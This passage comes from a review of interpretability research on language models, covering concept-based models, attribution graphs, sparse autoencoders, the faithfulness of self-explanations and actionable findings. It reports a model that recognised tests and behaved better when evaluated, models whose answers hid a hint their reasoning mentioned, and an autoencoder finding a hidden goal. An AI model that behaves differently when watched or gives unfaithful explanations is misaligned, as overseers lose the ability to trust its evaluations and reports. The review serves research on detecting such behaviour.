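Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid part of this loss in Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. They let other information through in two further channels, one for unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself and one for whatever remains. The score of any token is then an exact sum:

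score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

This resembles the table of contributions for the lender's formula, but it covers only the last step of the calculation. An ordinary transformer still computes which concepts are present, so a loan officer could see that the concept "debt" raised the score of "refuse", but not why the model detected that concept. Madsen and colleagues therefore do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

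They report that concepts account for 88 per cent of the contributions to the base model's scores, measured by absolute value. This figure includes unnamed concepts. For example, if named concepts contributed 1 point to a score, unnamed concepts 3 and the remainder 0.5, concepts would account for 89 per cent of the total, but named concepts would account for only 22 per cent.

On seven benchmarks, the base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9 to 55.4 for five other models. The other base models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so readability may explain little of the gaps. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the accuracy lost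 by adding the layer does not grow as models use more computing power.

The concept layer's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares a plain language model of 4.2 million parameters with concept-based versions of 4.9 to 9.8 million, so adding concepts can more than double the size of a very small model. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer makes up about 4 per cent of the parameters.

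In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported no sign that models designed to be readable would become efficient enough for the most advanced systems. That still seems right for weight-sparse models. Steerling-8B gives some reason to doubt it for concept-based models, though these leave far more of the calculation unexplained than weight-sparse models do.

### From one prompt to the whole model

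An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one token in response to one prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes how researchers draw one. They first build a replacement model, in which small networks called transcoders replace parts of the original and break its activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph's points are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidates for the next token, and its arrows show how much each point contributes to another. For the lender, a graph might show that the word "overdraft" activates a feature for debt, which then raises the score of "refuse".

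The replacement model is a surrogate, so a graph can be wrong wherever the surrogate imitates the original model inaccurately. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits found this way may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. They also explain that researchers draw a new graph for each prompt because the connections between features are too noisy to give a clean circuit when measured across all prompts.

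*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that graphs tracing the same concept share a stable core of features across prompts. It also measures stability within a single prompt by comparing graphs for neighbouring layers. From the middle layers onwards, two such graphs shared about 90 per cent of all the features found in either. This second result shows that the graph stabilises as the calculation proceeds, but it doesn't show that the graph would fit another prompt.

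The circuits in weight-sparse models cover a whole task rather than one prompt. But when Gao and colleagues checked the units of the quotation-mark circuit on the full range of training text, only some kept exactly the same meaning. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The others may serve other purposes, so describing a unit as a quotation-mark detector may be accurate only within this task.

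Claims about a whole language model often rest on sparse autoencoders, networks that represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then label the features. One well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Labeling it "Golden Gate Bridge" is a global claim, because the label implies that the feature means the same thing on every input that activates it.

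Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues that casts doubt on how much such dictionaries reveal. Autoencoders with different random starting points produced different sets of features, and random baselines did as well as fully trained autoencoders on some standard tests. Google DeepMind's team found that classifiers built on these features generally handled unfamiliar data no better than ordinary ones, contrary to its expectations. A label may still be accurate for the prompts someone has checked, but there is little reason to assume it holds for the rest.

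Orgad and colleagues also point out that many studies of the mechanisms in language models look at a single next token, whereas people normally use these models to write many tokens. An explanation of the whole page from the lender's model would need to link hundreds of predictions.

### Asking a model to explain itself

A user can prompt a language model to explain its own answer. This self-explanation is model-agnostic by the access definition, since it uses only inputs and outputs. But it requires a model that can generate text, while LIME and KernelSHAP work on any model that returns a score, such as a credit formula.

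A self-explanation is not always post hoc either, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each later prediction depends on that text. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation can change the answer. They also doubt that models have special access to their own calculations, because a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text.

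Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations help someone predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models acted as predictors. Each saw a case and the tested model's answer, then guessed its answer to a real case that differed in at most two features. The predictors guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated

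share of errors removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, the explanations would have cut errors by a third. The actual reductions ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations helped.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have inside knowledge of themselves by replacing each model's explanations with ones from models outside its family that had given the same answers. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations removed 35.9 per cent of the errors and the substitutes removed 31.7 per cent. Self-explanations also did better in the other four families, but by smaller margins. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know something about themselves that other models cannot work out from the answers. The evidence is reasonable,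 but the effect is small, since the substitutes provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit.

The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer for 5 to 15 per cent of the predictions, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures in its explanation. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

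Explanations removed 43 per cent of the errors on diabetes but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. All the main tests used yes-or-no questions about short lists of features, so they are weak evidence about long, open-ended answers. The predictors were also language models, and people might make less use of the same explanations.

Another way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the model's text mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers themselves:

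| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

With the first three models, someone who read only the answers would almost never learn about the hint. Whether an interface displays the reasoning can therefore matter more than which model it uses. Even when the reasoning mentions the hint, this does not prove that the reasoning is faithful, because it does not show how much the hint affected the answer.

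Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness are poorly suited to language models. These tests remove the words that an explanation identifies as important and check whether the prediction changes. A model may still give the same answer because it relies on knowledge from its training, and this result suggests that the explanation was wrong. It may also give a different answer because the damaged text looks odd, even if the removed words were unimportant.

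Researchers who have a model's weights can compare its written reasoning with its internal computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* does this with attribution graphs of selected reasoning sentences. Outsiders without access to the weights or activations cannot draw such graphs, train a sparse autoencoder on the model, find a circuit by freezing units, or change the model's activity while it runs.

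Google DeepMind's post gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being evaluated, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Outsiders running the same tests through an interface would have seen only the 0 per cent rate. The true rate is not necessarily 8 per cent, because the subtraction could also have had side effects, which Google DeepMind's team considers a central difficulty with this kind of test.

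### Findings that developers can act on

Subtracting a direction in this way is called steering, which developers can do but loan applicants cannot. With such uses in mind, Orgad and colleagues define research on a model as actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

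The actionability of research can be rated on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, and validation is how well the evidence shows that the action works. The claim "Our findings could make lending fairer" is neither concrete nor validated. The recommendation "Switch off this feature, which responds to foreign surnames" is concrete. It would also be validated if researchers had switched the feature off and found that decisions on real loan applications became fairer and that the model still did its other work equally well.

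Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to specify who could act on their findings:

| Audience | Possible action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; ways to change behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy a model | Fix failures in a particular application | Explanations of errors |
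| Experts in the field of use | Check the reasoning; improve how they work | Explanations in terms of that field |
| End users | Accept or override an output | A simple rationale; controls for the model's behaviour |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | Summaries of the whole system |

Scale matters in the first row, where developers need detail about single examples, and in the last row, where auditors need a summary of the system. Access matters too, because most ways of changing a model's behaviour from the inside require its weights.

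Orgad and colleagues object that researchers mostly compare interpretability methods with one another, rather than with ordinary alternatives such as rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning (training the model a little further). This objection follows from their definition of an action. If a better prompt could have achieved the same result, the insight from interpretability did not change what the developer could do.

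*AxBench* (2025) compares steering methods by testing whether they can bring a chosen concept into a model's responses. Its main finding is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Orgad and colleagues report more broadly that prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this result. They used labelled data to choose and name the sparse autoencoders' features, and got them to perform nearly as well on the benchmark as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. This suggests that the autoencoders had already learned useful features and that the earlier evaluation had picked them badly. However, one attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they can find features without labelled data, and developers who have such data could use it for fine-tuning instead.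 Nearly matching LoRA is also a modest achievement if a written instruction works as well.

Madsen and colleagues tested Steerling-8B on the same benchmark. Its named concepts are already directions that the model uses, so developers do not have to search for them. Extra training raised its average score for expressing the concept from 1.07 to 1.25 and its average score for text quality from 0.97 to 1.06. The harmonic mean of the two averages rose to 1.15, but the average of the harmonic means for individual responses was 0.96. The second figure is lower because some responses express the concept well but read badly, or the reverse. These figures compare Steerling-8B with an earlier version of itself, so they do not show whether steering it works better than prompting.

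For Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering had a clear advantage over the ordinary alternatives. Google DeepMind's team argues that fine-tuning the model to ignore signs of a test would have required test data realistic enough to pass for normal use, which is very hard to produce. The best steering method used a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The researchers needed access to the model's activations but little understanding of them.

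Herrewijnen and colleagues say that self-explanations can be actionable for people without such access. They suggest that a doctor could treat one as an argument to check against the evidence, whether or not it describes the model's calculation. But they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion. If an explanation cites a test result that supports a diagnosis, the doctor can check the result without knowing whether it influenced the model. A developer trying to fix a wrong diagnosis does need to know, because changing how the model handles that test would not help if the error came from somewhere else.

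### Should research aim at a use?

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few features. Neel Nanda and his colleagues now think they would have progressed much faster by trying the autoencoders on tasks. When they did, the autoencoders did poorly at removing knowledge from a model but better at discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

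They therefore advise researchers to choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. They can also follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, but should then find a task that tests the result or move on.

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answers them with the history of Venetian glass. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, which were extremely useful. After the Dutch invented the spyglass, Galileo built better ones from Murano glass, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because they revealed distant ships. He then pointed one at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks language models offer a similar chance to study what thinking is, and that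 researchers should take it even without an application in mind.

A reader objected that Galileo was trying to settle a major question of his time, whether the Earth goes round the Sun, rather than acting out of idle curiosity. Bau agreed and revised the post. The revised example is closer to the pragmatic approach, in which a proxy task can be just a prediction that might turn out wrong. The test of the bracket-counting circuit on long lists would qualify as a proxy task, although it had no commercial or safety purpose.

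The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether researchers must be able to say in advance where a question will lead. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Another replies that nearly all progress comes from small, deliberate improvements. Neither argument establishes how researchers should divide their time, because famous discoveries do not show how many curiosity-driven projects led nowhere, and small improvements may depend on earlier, unplanned discoveries.

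A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes the more practical objection that the pragmatic approach puts interpretability researchers, who have to do the extra work of looking inside a model, in competition with people who skip that work. It predicts that the surviving projects will be those that score well, even if others explain more. This is a risk if every project has to outperform prompting, but Orgad and colleagues do not ask for that. They want the field to track what its findings make possible, and they accept that exploratory work may have no immediate use.

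One of Orgad and colleagues' own examples supports allowing more time to find a use for research, since a two-week limit might have ended a project that later proved useful. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain transformer layers as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. Orgad and colleagues rate that paper low on both concreteness and validation. Other researchers later built on its description to develop methods for editing facts in a model, which Orgad and colleagues rate high on both.
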